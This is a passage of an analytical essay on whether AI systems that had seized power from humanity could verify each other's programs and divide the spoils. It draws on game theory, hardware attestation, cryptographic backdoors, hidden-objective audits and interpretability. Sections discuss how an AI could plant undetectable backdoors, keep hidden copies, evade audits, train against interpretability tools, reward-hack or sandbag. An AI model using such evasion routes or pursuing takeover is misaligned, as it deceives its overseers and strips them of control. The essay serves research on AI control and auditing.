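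The researchers determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine remain open because they depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search has failed, and that question leads to an unsolved problem in logic. For their main results, the researchers assume that a program can't prove this, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

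In one model of partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code. It works out how it would respond to each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold called its caution.

They then prove a limit on what such programs can achieve. A player has undetectable deviations if, regardless of its original program and what it learns about the opponent, it can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player chooses. If both players can do this, and neither picks its program at random, the outcomes they can reach are exactly those of the original game without readable programs. This is because the opponent sees no difference and responds the same way. The player can therefore choose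 the best action against that response, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect.

Reading much of the other side's code is not enough if the part that matters stays hidden. If A could add a clause that took effect only after the victory, without changing anything B could observe, B would have no more reason to trust A than if it had read nothing. Tests have the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a program known only by its behaviour on test inputs can behave in any way on all other inputs. Testing can deter cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real occasion, and A could probably tell easily whether it had really won.

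The researchers also computed the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, four simulate their opponent against simpler programs, and two are DUPOC and CUPOD. If both programs in a game cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both sides always cooperate; in another, they always defect; and in the third, they both cooperate with probability 11/18. To see which would emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. The share ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two programs designed to defect only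 against DUPOC or only against CUPOD. It was 95.9% with the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the open problem.

They then varied transparency, the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, where 0 means no information and 1 means certainty. One kind of signal tended to mix up programs that behave alike, and another tended to mix up programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

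| Caution (α) | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Under the opposite assumption about the open problem, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

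In the running example, B gets 40 by striking early. Waiting gets it 50 if A's promise binds and between 10 and 30 if the promise fails. B should wait if it is at least 50% sure of the promise when failure would leave it with 30, or at least 75% sure when failure would leave it with 10. This suggests that B can reasonably wait without being certain of A's promise, which is encouraging for the proposal.

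The thresholds in the table don't show how much of A's code B would need to see, because they come from a world of eight known programs, where knowing which program an opponent is means knowing everything about it. But A could write any program, including one that B had never considered.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Mathematical proofs about opponents are impractical for most real software, but large language models can read code and judge what it will probably do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and strategy names hidden, and 84% of the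 time with every name in the code scrambled. Today's models are much stronger and would presumably do better. But the programs were not written to deceive anyone, and the test covered only a short game against a harmless opponent.

In a further experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their score, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped.

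The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types. When the researchers modelled how a mixed population would evolve, the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable.

The cooperation that did occur is hard to attribute to readable code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied more on how the opponent had behaved. Agents that meet repeatedly can punish a cheat in the next round, but B could not do this after a decisive defeat.

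Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had a language model write programs in response to other programs. They did this because one neural network can't interpret another's parameters, whereas a language model can read ordinary code. Their method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. These tasks reward cooperation, so they are a weaker test of whether readable code can restrain a party that would gain by cheating.

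*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with nine strategies written in ordinary English. The strategies took turns as dictator, the player who chooses whether to share a sum of money equally or take all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the dictator would do. Mirror, which shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 reached the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively.

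Mirror has the same ambiguity as A's promise to honour the split exactly when B does. When two such strategies meet, their rules allow either sharing or taking. The language model that judged the game chose sharing, and Glass attributes this choice to the model rather than the strategies. A and B would need to know in advance that their interpreter would also choose sharing. The payoffs also favoured generosity, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The model also carried out each strategy as written, so no strategy could break its promise.

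Reading an opponent's code has not always helped. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament, open to any program, in which each program received its opponent's code. Analysing that code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

AI agents have also cooperated outside experiments of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of incidents in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents worked together. Those agents shared a goal, unlike rivals dividing a prize.

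## Checking what another AI is running and what it wants

The theory of readable programs assumes that each player receives the other's true program. Two allied AI systems, A and B, would have to verify this themselves. Before B could rely on a program A showed it, B would need to know that A's machines were running that program, that A was running nothing else that mattered, that A would not replace the program later, and what the program would do once A had won.

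### Is this the program being run?

One way to show a distant party what a computer is running is hardware attestation, which relies on a secret signing key that the manufacturer stores inside a chip. When A's machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. B sends the chip a random number, which stops A from replaying an old answer, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together. B then checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer.

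A valid signature proves that whatever signed the software's fingerprint had the manufacturer's key. B must trust that the manufacturer hasn't given A the key and that A can't extract it from the chip. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted such keys from commercial processors, and A would have physical access to all of its own machines. If the allies had captured the chip factories, any ally running one could also make chips that would sign anything.

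Another proposal uses timing instead of a secret key. B writes a program that takes 10 seconds on the exact hardware A claims to have, but would take 20 seconds on the fastest machine that could simulate it. If A returns the right answer after 10.5 seconds, it probably ran the program directly rather than in a simulation it controls. This works only if B knows the fastest machine A could have, which is hard to know if A may design its own chips.

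A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't depend on trusted chips. A runs a program and sends B the output with a short string that B can check much faster than it could rerun the program. If the output were wrong, A would have almost no chance of producing a string that passed. In zero-knowledge versions, B learns that the output is correct and nothing else. A could then prove something about its program without exposing code that B might search for weaknesses. This would ease Fearon's problem that a party can ruin its plans by revealing them.

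Producing these proofs takes far more work than the computation itself, and they are only as reliable as the software that creates and checks them. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a security review of Miden VM, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs about programs. The reviewers found that the system failed to validate an input supplied by the prover. A dishonest prover could have used this flaw to forge signatures and steal account holders' money. Even a flawless proof shows only that a particular program produced a particular output. A could prove that its treaty program had output a decision to honour the split while a different program directed the attack.

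A third method is to audit logs. A records its computations, publishes a fingerprint of each part so that it can't alter the record later, and lets B rerun parts chosen at random. If A had falsified 1% of the record, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But a betrayal might take only a moment, and if A had falsified one part in a million, the same 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance.

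### Is anything else running?

B could confirm that the treaty program was running correctly on every machine A had disclosed and still miss a copy of A running in a data centre it didn't know about. Attestation, proofs of computation and logs can show that a program is running, but B can rule out other programs only if it knows independently how much hardware A has.

With that knowledge, B could try to use up A's spare computing power. Suppose A's machines have 100 units and the agreed program needs 60. B gives A enough puzzles to occupy the other 40, choosing ones that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. If A returns the solutions on time, it should have nothing left for secret work.

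A could defeat this scheme in several ways. If it had another 30 units hidden, it could solve the puzzles as before and keep the 30 free. If it found a method twice as fast as the one B knew, the puzzles would take only 20 units. The allies could make such tricks harder by standardising their hardware. But a dormant copy of A needs only storage, so it could wait on a disk until the puzzles stopped.

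The scheme also takes a lot of computing power. Fighting would waste 20 of the prize of 100, so if the prize were mainly computing power and the puzzles permanently occupied more than a fifth of it, A and B would do better to fight. Running the puzzles would also leave them less capacity to defend themselves against anyone else. The scheme's proposer could picture it being used only for short periods, such as during an important negotiation, or where one side was already much stronger and could protect the other.

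Checking that machines are switched off is easier. In AI Futures Project's story, the AIs switch off most of the world's AI computing power. An idle data centre uses little electricity and gives off little heat. Hidden sites remain a problem, but B might estimate the total number of advanced chips from the records of the few factories that make them, if nobody had falsified those records.

In the running example, B has no reason to strike early if A's chance of winning after the victory is at most 0.7, so B can miss some hidden chips as long as they would not raise A's chance above that. B can tolerate less hidden hardware under mutual rewriting, because A could erase its old goals from every system B knew about and keep one unchanged copy. That copy might know the rewritten system well enough to take it over again.

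### Will the same program run tomorrow?

A check shows a machine's state at one moment. B could repeat the check every hour, but it would still learn of a change only after A had made it. Repeated checks protect B only if it can still fight on reasonable terms when it discovers the change, so the time between checks must be shorter than the time A needs to turn a secret change into a decisive advantage.

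Alternatively, the allies could lock their programs by using hardware that rejects any update unless both have signed it, so neither could change its program alone. But B would have to trust hardware that sat in A's buildings for years. Either ally could also refuse to sign the other's urgent repair until it got something in return. And A could leave the locked machines alone and build new, unlocked ones.

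Locking is even harder for an AI that learns, because learning changes its parameters and therefore its fingerprint. If B insists on a fixed fingerprint, A has to stop learning. B could instead fix only the learning procedure, but A's behaviour could then change without breaking the agreement, so B would need to know what A would learn to want as well as what A wants now.

### How far proof reaches for ordinary software

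Programmers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that ordinary code has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification suits parties that distrust each other because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one. B could therefore let A write the proofs about A's own code.

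Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 small test programs that feed input to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that a compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. Claude also patched bugs it found.

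The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, one thread of execution, and a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers the whole run of a program on x86, a much more common type of processor. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program that the machine executes. This would matter to A and B because a dishonest compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine code, can add instructions that aren't in the source.

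As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only its own model and specification, which is the exact statement of what the program should do. "Does not crash" is easy to specify because it means much the same for every program. The absence of logic bugs is harder to specify, because these bugs break implicit rules about how a particular piece of software should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

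"Honours an even split" is closer to one of those implicit rules, and A and B would have to define it precisely enough for a proof checker.

### Why a network's parameters do not reveal its goals

The ordinary code in a neural network does little more than multiply and add numbers in a fixed pattern. A could prove that this code was correct, but the proof would hold whether the parameters made the network honest or treacherous. A large network has billions of parameters, and no single one specifies a goal. The network's goals are patterns in what it would do across many situations, including some that have never occurred. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino doubted that AIs could reason about each other's source code if that code was a neural network.

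Cryptographers have shown that inspection can fail even when the inspector sees everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes hidden mechanisms, called backdoors, that let someone with a secret key control a network's output by slightly altering its input. In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a network that decides on loans. The firm could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

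One of their constructions works on any model. The firm adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the output if they do. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. Without the key, the bank could test the altered model for years and never find an input on which it behaves differently from the original. The backdoor can survive further training, but an inspector who can read the network might notice the extra component.

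Another construction hides the backdoor even if the bank examines the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the resulting network from a clean one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so it does not show that a backdoor could be hidden this well in a large language model.

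*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to obfuscated networks, which their designers have scrambled to hide how they work without changing what they do. This extension may be less of a threat to B, which could presumably see that A's network was scrambled and refuse to deal.

A could trigger a backdoor to change its behaviour after the victory by sending its own machines a message that only it could sign. If B could not detect the backdoor, A could deviate in the kind of undetectable way that makes readable code useless in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues.

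Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable it, but a designer who knows how much noise to expect can make the backdoor withstand it. A better remedy is for the trainer to prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the other side supplied or both sides generated together. This could work for a network that the allies trained from the start, but it would come too late for A itself unless A agreed to replace itself with a newly trained system. The proof also rules out only deliberate tampering, and an honestly trained network can still be misaligned.

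### Audits for hidden objectives

These theorems concern the worst case. To learn how well inspectors do in practice, researchers have planted objectives in language models and asked others to find them. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. The team that failed was the only one that could only chat with the model, without access to its parameters or training data. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only question the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

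Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues automated such audits in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained every version not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

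| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second language model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, and the target often revealed what it had learned in its continuations. Tools that read the target's internal activity did worse than the best tools of this kind, though they sometimes helped a great deal. One of them breaks that activity down into recognisable concepts, and in one model it raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

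The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from examples rather than from documents describing it, and their training had penalised confessions. On these models, tools that read internal activity did slightly worse on average than chat alone. An ally that controlled its own training could presumably make itself hard to audit in the same way.

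The investigator was a small model, and today's best models would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than goals that develop throughout training. B's task would also be harder because the investigator knew that each model was hiding something, and B would not know this about A. The success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a model that was hiding nothing.

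### What interpretability tools can read

The leading teams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have become more modest about what they can achieve soon. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, Smith described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

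Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its working models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

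In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one such tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped AI investigators audit a deliberately misaligned model, even without that model's training data.

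Such a tool would be valuable to B, since A might behave well only during tests. But the tool's training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so B would have to check the descriptions in other ways. A could also train itself against the tool until the descriptions looked innocent.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that earlier work, including Cammarata's own, mistook ordinary learning for a hopeless tangle. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, who wrote the essay, estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, B would have a much better starting point, but B could not predict what the whole network would do after a victory just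 from knowing what each part detects.

### Can AIs make themselves readable?

Sceptics compare two AIs that exchange parameters to two people who exchange brain scans. Each would have a lot of data about the other and still not know whether to trust them. Smarter AIs would presumably be better at inspecting each other, but they would also be better at deception, and nobody knows which would improve faster. B could try to run a complete copy of A and watch what it did, but that might take more computing power than B could spare, and the copy might realise it was in a simulation.

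Defenders reply that an AI could redesign itself to be easy to inspect, whereas human brains evolved without any need for outsiders to read them. A could write a simple program to negotiate and act for it. B could then inspect that program without having to understand the rest of A, which would also protect A's secrets. However, B would still need to check that A will obey the program after the victory.

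Defenders also point out that an inspector does not have to be cleverer than the party it inspects. Airport security works on people who could outwit the guards, because for most of them smuggling isn't worth the risk. In the running example, A might hide a plan to demand 70 after the victory. If B finds the plan in time, B attacks and A gets 40. If *d* is B's chance of finding it in time, A expects 40*d* + 70(1 − *d*) from cheating and 50 from honesty. Inspection therefore makes honesty the better choice for A if *d* is above two-thirds.

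The chance of detection needed to deter A rises to 80% if A could take 90 after the victory. False alarms raise it too, because an honest A also gets only 40 if B attacks by mistake. If B wrongly accused an honest A 30% of the time, it would have to catch about 77% of real plans to deter A from trying to take 70.

No method in *AuditBench* reached a two-thirds success rate overall, though stronger investigators might. A would also choose the plan that B was least likely to find, so average success rates overstate B's chances. B could counter this by keeping some of its tests secret, so that A could not practise against them. Undetectable backdoors are more serious, because they could reduce B's chance of finding the plan to almost nothing. B's best protection would be to insist on a kind of system that can't contain them, or on proof of how A trained the system.

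A mistake would also be far worse for B than for an airport, because guards who miss a smuggler can learn from the error, while B may not survive to try again. B would therefore want a wide margin of safety and would have to check A's whole design, since A needs only one plan that works.

A reply to Marcellino suggests that superintelligences that emerge after a long period of rapid self-improvement may not be neural networks. If A and B could write themselves as ordinary programs with clear goals, they could use formal verification directly, and A's proofs would convince B even if B distrusted everything else about A. Nobody has shown how to build a highly capable AI this way. The approach would also be of little use to allies that are still neural networks when they win, because they have to make a deal before then.

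### Would mutual verification show that alignment was solvable?

Some sceptics go further and argue that if AIs could verify each other's goals, people would never have lost control of them. Anyone able to read an AI's goals could check each new system before releasing it and discard the bad ones. So a story in which misaligned AIs defeat humanity and then trust each other seems to require that goals are unreadable at first and readable later.

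The argument is sound in principle. A method that let B read A's goals reliably would also have let A's developers read them, and they could have kept training new systems until one passed. But the AIs might discover the method only after they had taken control, when they were more capable than any human researcher. *AI 2027* relies on this possibility when its two AIs build their joint successor.

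The AIs' task might also be easier than their developers' task. Developers want a system that serves human values, which nobody has managed to specify exactly. If A and B use conditional commitments or a treaty-enforcing AI, they only need to check that a program will respect a division of property. An honest A would also accept a redesign that took a lot of resources to win B's trust, and B could refuse to deal with any ally that wouldn't. Developers could also insist on building only systems they can inspect, but a company that did might fall behind its competitors.

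These advantages shrink when the parties plan to merge. To rewrite each other's goals or build a joint successor, A and B must give a powerful system exactly the goals they choose and confirm that it has them, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to do. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against scenarios in which AIs much like today's seize control and merge soon afterwards, since those AIs would have had little time to solve a problem their developers had just failed to solve.

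## Deciding each party's share

Even if A and B could verify everything they needed to know and could never break a deal, they would still have to choose one. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 avoids a fight, but before the victory A would prefer 60 and B would prefer that A get 40.

### The split that strength implies

Economists begin with the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. Before the victory, A and B each expect 40, because B would attack early if there were no deal. After the victory, A expects 70 from a fight and B expects 10.

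The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If they bargain before the victory and A gets *x*, A gains *x* − 40 and B gains 60 − *x*. The product (*x* − 40)(60 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 50. After the victory, the product is (*x* − 70)(90 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 80. A binding deal would therefore be 50-50 if struck before the victory and 80-20 if struck afterwards.

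B gets its 50 only because it can attack early. If it couldn't, B's alternative to an early deal would be the later deal, and A would have no reason to offer more than 20.

In both cases, each party gets what it would get by fighting plus half of the 20 saved by not fighting. The shares match the chances of winning, as in Alexander's 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks, but only because A and B would lose the same amount by fighting. In general, A's share is *pV* + (*C*<sub>B</sub> − *C*<sub>A</sub>)/2. If A would lose 5 by fighting and B would lose 15, A would get 55 even though the two were equally strong.

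### Reasonable rules that disagree

Nash derived his solution from a few principles, one of which is that removing options the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected this principle in 1975 and proposed a different rule. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

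The two rules agree in the running example, where each party could gain at most 20 and gets half of that. They give different shares if B has no use for more than 40 units of the prize. Before the victory, a fight would then be worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 to B and still 40 to A, so A could gain at most 50 from a deal and B at most 30.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting |
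|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 65 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 71.25 | 28.75 | 31.25 | 18.75 |

A would argue for the second rule and B for the first. Both could give principled reasons, and greater intelligence would not obviously settle the disagreement. Either division would be much better for both than a fight, but they could still fight if each insisted on its own rule.

### Arming before the talks

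When shares depend on strength, a party can gain from weapons it never uses. Suppose A could spend 4 units before the talks to raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. The Nash solution would then give it 60, or 56 after the expense. B would be left with 40, but could restore the balance by also spending 4. Both would then arm, and each would get 46 instead of 50.

Threats work in the same way. If A built a device that reduced B's payoff by 20 whenever talks failed, B's disagreement value would fall from 40 to 20, and A's share would rise from 50 to 60.

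Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether superintelligent AIs would fall into this trap. One imagined a benevolent AI that meets another AI and suspects it is a paperclip maximiser. The first AI visibly protects its power supply to discourage an attack. The other responds, and the resulting arms race could end in war.

The second participant replied that the race would never start. Both AIs would predict the losses each would suffer from it, account for them in their bargain, and merge immediately. If the paperclip maximiser could destroy half of what the other AI valued, the merged AI would just make more paperclips. The first participant objected that this would reward the paperclip maximiser for acquiring a weapon that could do such damage, or for faking one, as a state might by parading wooden missiles.

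The second participant is right about parties who start to bargain before either has armed. A and B could foresee that arming would leave them with 46 each, so they could agree to ban the weapons and split the prize evenly. But a bargain can't change what the parties did before they started bargaining. A and B would start after a campaign against humanity, and an AI that expected to bargain with its allies later would have had reason to build more weapons than the campaign needed.

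Some rules for dividing the prize encourage arming less than others. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied parties who can first invest in "guns", which improve their disagreement point but leave less to divide. When the parties are alike, both do best under the rule that gives the disagreement point the least influence. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can reduce the losses from conflict. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade to the problem. In its model, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but at least one other rule can support peace without arming if the gains from trade are large enough.

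A and B might, for example, agree to divide the prize as evenly as they can without making either of them prefer a fight. If A raised its chance of winning a fight to 0.6, it would gain nothing, because a fight would be worth 50 to it and an even split already gives it that much. If its chance rose to 0.8, a fight would be worth 70, so A would get 70 under this rule, and any other rule would have to give it at least that much to keep it from fighting. The parties would have to adopt the rule early, because after the victory A would prefer the Nash solution, which gives it 80.

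### Hidden strength and hidden goals

These calculations assume that each party knows the other's strength and goals. If B could hide that it has no use for more than 40 units, A would treat it as an ordinary equal, and the Nash solution would give each 50. B would then get all 40 units it can use, instead of 35, and the other 10 would go to waste.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such problems can be impossible to eliminate. Suppose A owns a chip factory that B might buy. Each knows only what the factory is worth to itself, and either might value it more. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever B values the factory more than A does. B gains by understating its value, and A gains by overstating its own. A procedure could reward both for honesty, but the rewards would exceed their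 combined gain from the sale. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure misses every sale in which B's value exceeds A's by less than 25.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to dividing the spoils, because A and B both know that some deal is better than fighting. Hidden strength can still lead to war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with a model in which one country makes a single offer to another whose strength it doesn't know.

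The running example shows how this happens. After the victory, A doesn't know whether B would win a fight with probability 0.2 or has a hidden reserve that raises its chance to 0.5. A weak B will accept 10, but a strong B needs 40. If A offers 40, B always accepts and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A can expect only 40. The low offer is better for A unless it thinks B is at least 60% likely to be strong. If B is strong and A thinks that's unlikely, they fight, although both would have preferred an even split.

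A strong B might avoid this by proving its strength. This often works, because when strong parties can prove their strength, a party that offers no proof looks weak. But an inspection may also expose a vulnerability. In Di Giovanni and Clifton's example, the second country has a weak point in one of two places, and anyone who inspects its army will learn which. The first country would gain by attacking the right place and lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack unless it knows which is which. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though this can mean war.

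In the online discussion about arms races, the second participant suggested that one side could promise the other a larger share in advance if an agreed inspection confirmed that the other had a secret advantage. Critics replied that even mentioning a secret advantage reveals information, and that the secret might be a way to cheat on the promise. One critic argued that the sides would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, so they would have to build something like the merged AI before they could bargain.

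Di Giovanni and Clifton show how conditional commitments could do this without an arbiter. Each party submits a program that determines how the party acts and whether it discloses its secrets, depending on the other party's program. B's program would reveal B's strength and weak point only to a program bound to accept a certain division and not to exploit the weak point. If A submitted any other program, B's would reveal nothing and hold A's payoff as low as it could. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain every efficient outcome that each party, given its private information, prefers to this punishment.

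Their first version works only between matching programs, like CliqueBot. A second version simulates the other program instead, which carries a small risk of exploitation. In either case, showing a program to the other side might expose the secrets stored with it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both AIs in a secure box, where they could read each other's full code and report only what the programs had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. A and B would have to trust the box as much as they would attested hardware.

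The theorem also assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure. Like Tennenholtz's theorem about readable programs, it does not determine which outcome the parties should choose.

### Locking in a demand too soon

The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In a research agenda on bargaining between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before seeing that the other has done the same. The two demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

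A more careful AI might bind its successor to demand 60% unless the other side had already made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this might not solve the problem, because a rival that knows the successor will give way has a reason to demand more. Each AI might therefore prefer the unconditional commitment.

Suppose that before the victory, A and B can each either lock in a demand for 55 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 55 and the other gets 45. If both do, they fight and get 40 each. A party that locks in therefore gains 5 if the other stays flexible and loses 5 if the other locks in too. A should lock in if it thinks B is more likely than not to stay flexible. B may reason the same way about A, so two rational parties can both guess wrong and end up fighting.

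Faster verification would help prevent a clash, because a party that saw the other's commitment in time could give way. But the first to commit would then get 55, so both would have a reason to hurry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

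AI systems that can read each other's code may still fail to agree. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. An early slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, and a later slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and if the assistants choose different slots, neither owner gets anything. Each owner expects the other's program to give way if their own always insists on their favourite slot. Both therefore submit programs that always insist, and the meeting never takes place.

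### Making a failed bargain less costly

Parties that can't agree on a fair split may still agree to make failure less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. If both delegates demand it and send armies, each country gets −5 from the war. If only one delegate demands it, that delegate's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1. The governments can't predict what their delegates will do, so they can't tell whether any particular settlement would be an improvement.

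The countries instead agree to forbid armies and to instruct the delegates to treat a clash of demands as though it were still worth −5. The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they presumably make the same choices. But without armies, a clash is actually worth 1 to each country.

A and B could do something similar with a simulated war, one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's main examples:

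1. A and B each hand the negotiation to a delegate and bind themselves to accept the result.
2. Each delegate either demands 55 or stays flexible, and treats a clash as worth 40 to its side, just as if war would follow.
3. If the demands clash, A and B do not fight. They simulate the war, or draw lots at the same odds, and the winner takes the prize.

| What the delegates do | Value without the agreement | Value the delegates use | True value under the agreement |
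|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay flexible | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one demands 55 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |
| Both demand 55 | 40 each | 40 each | 50 each |

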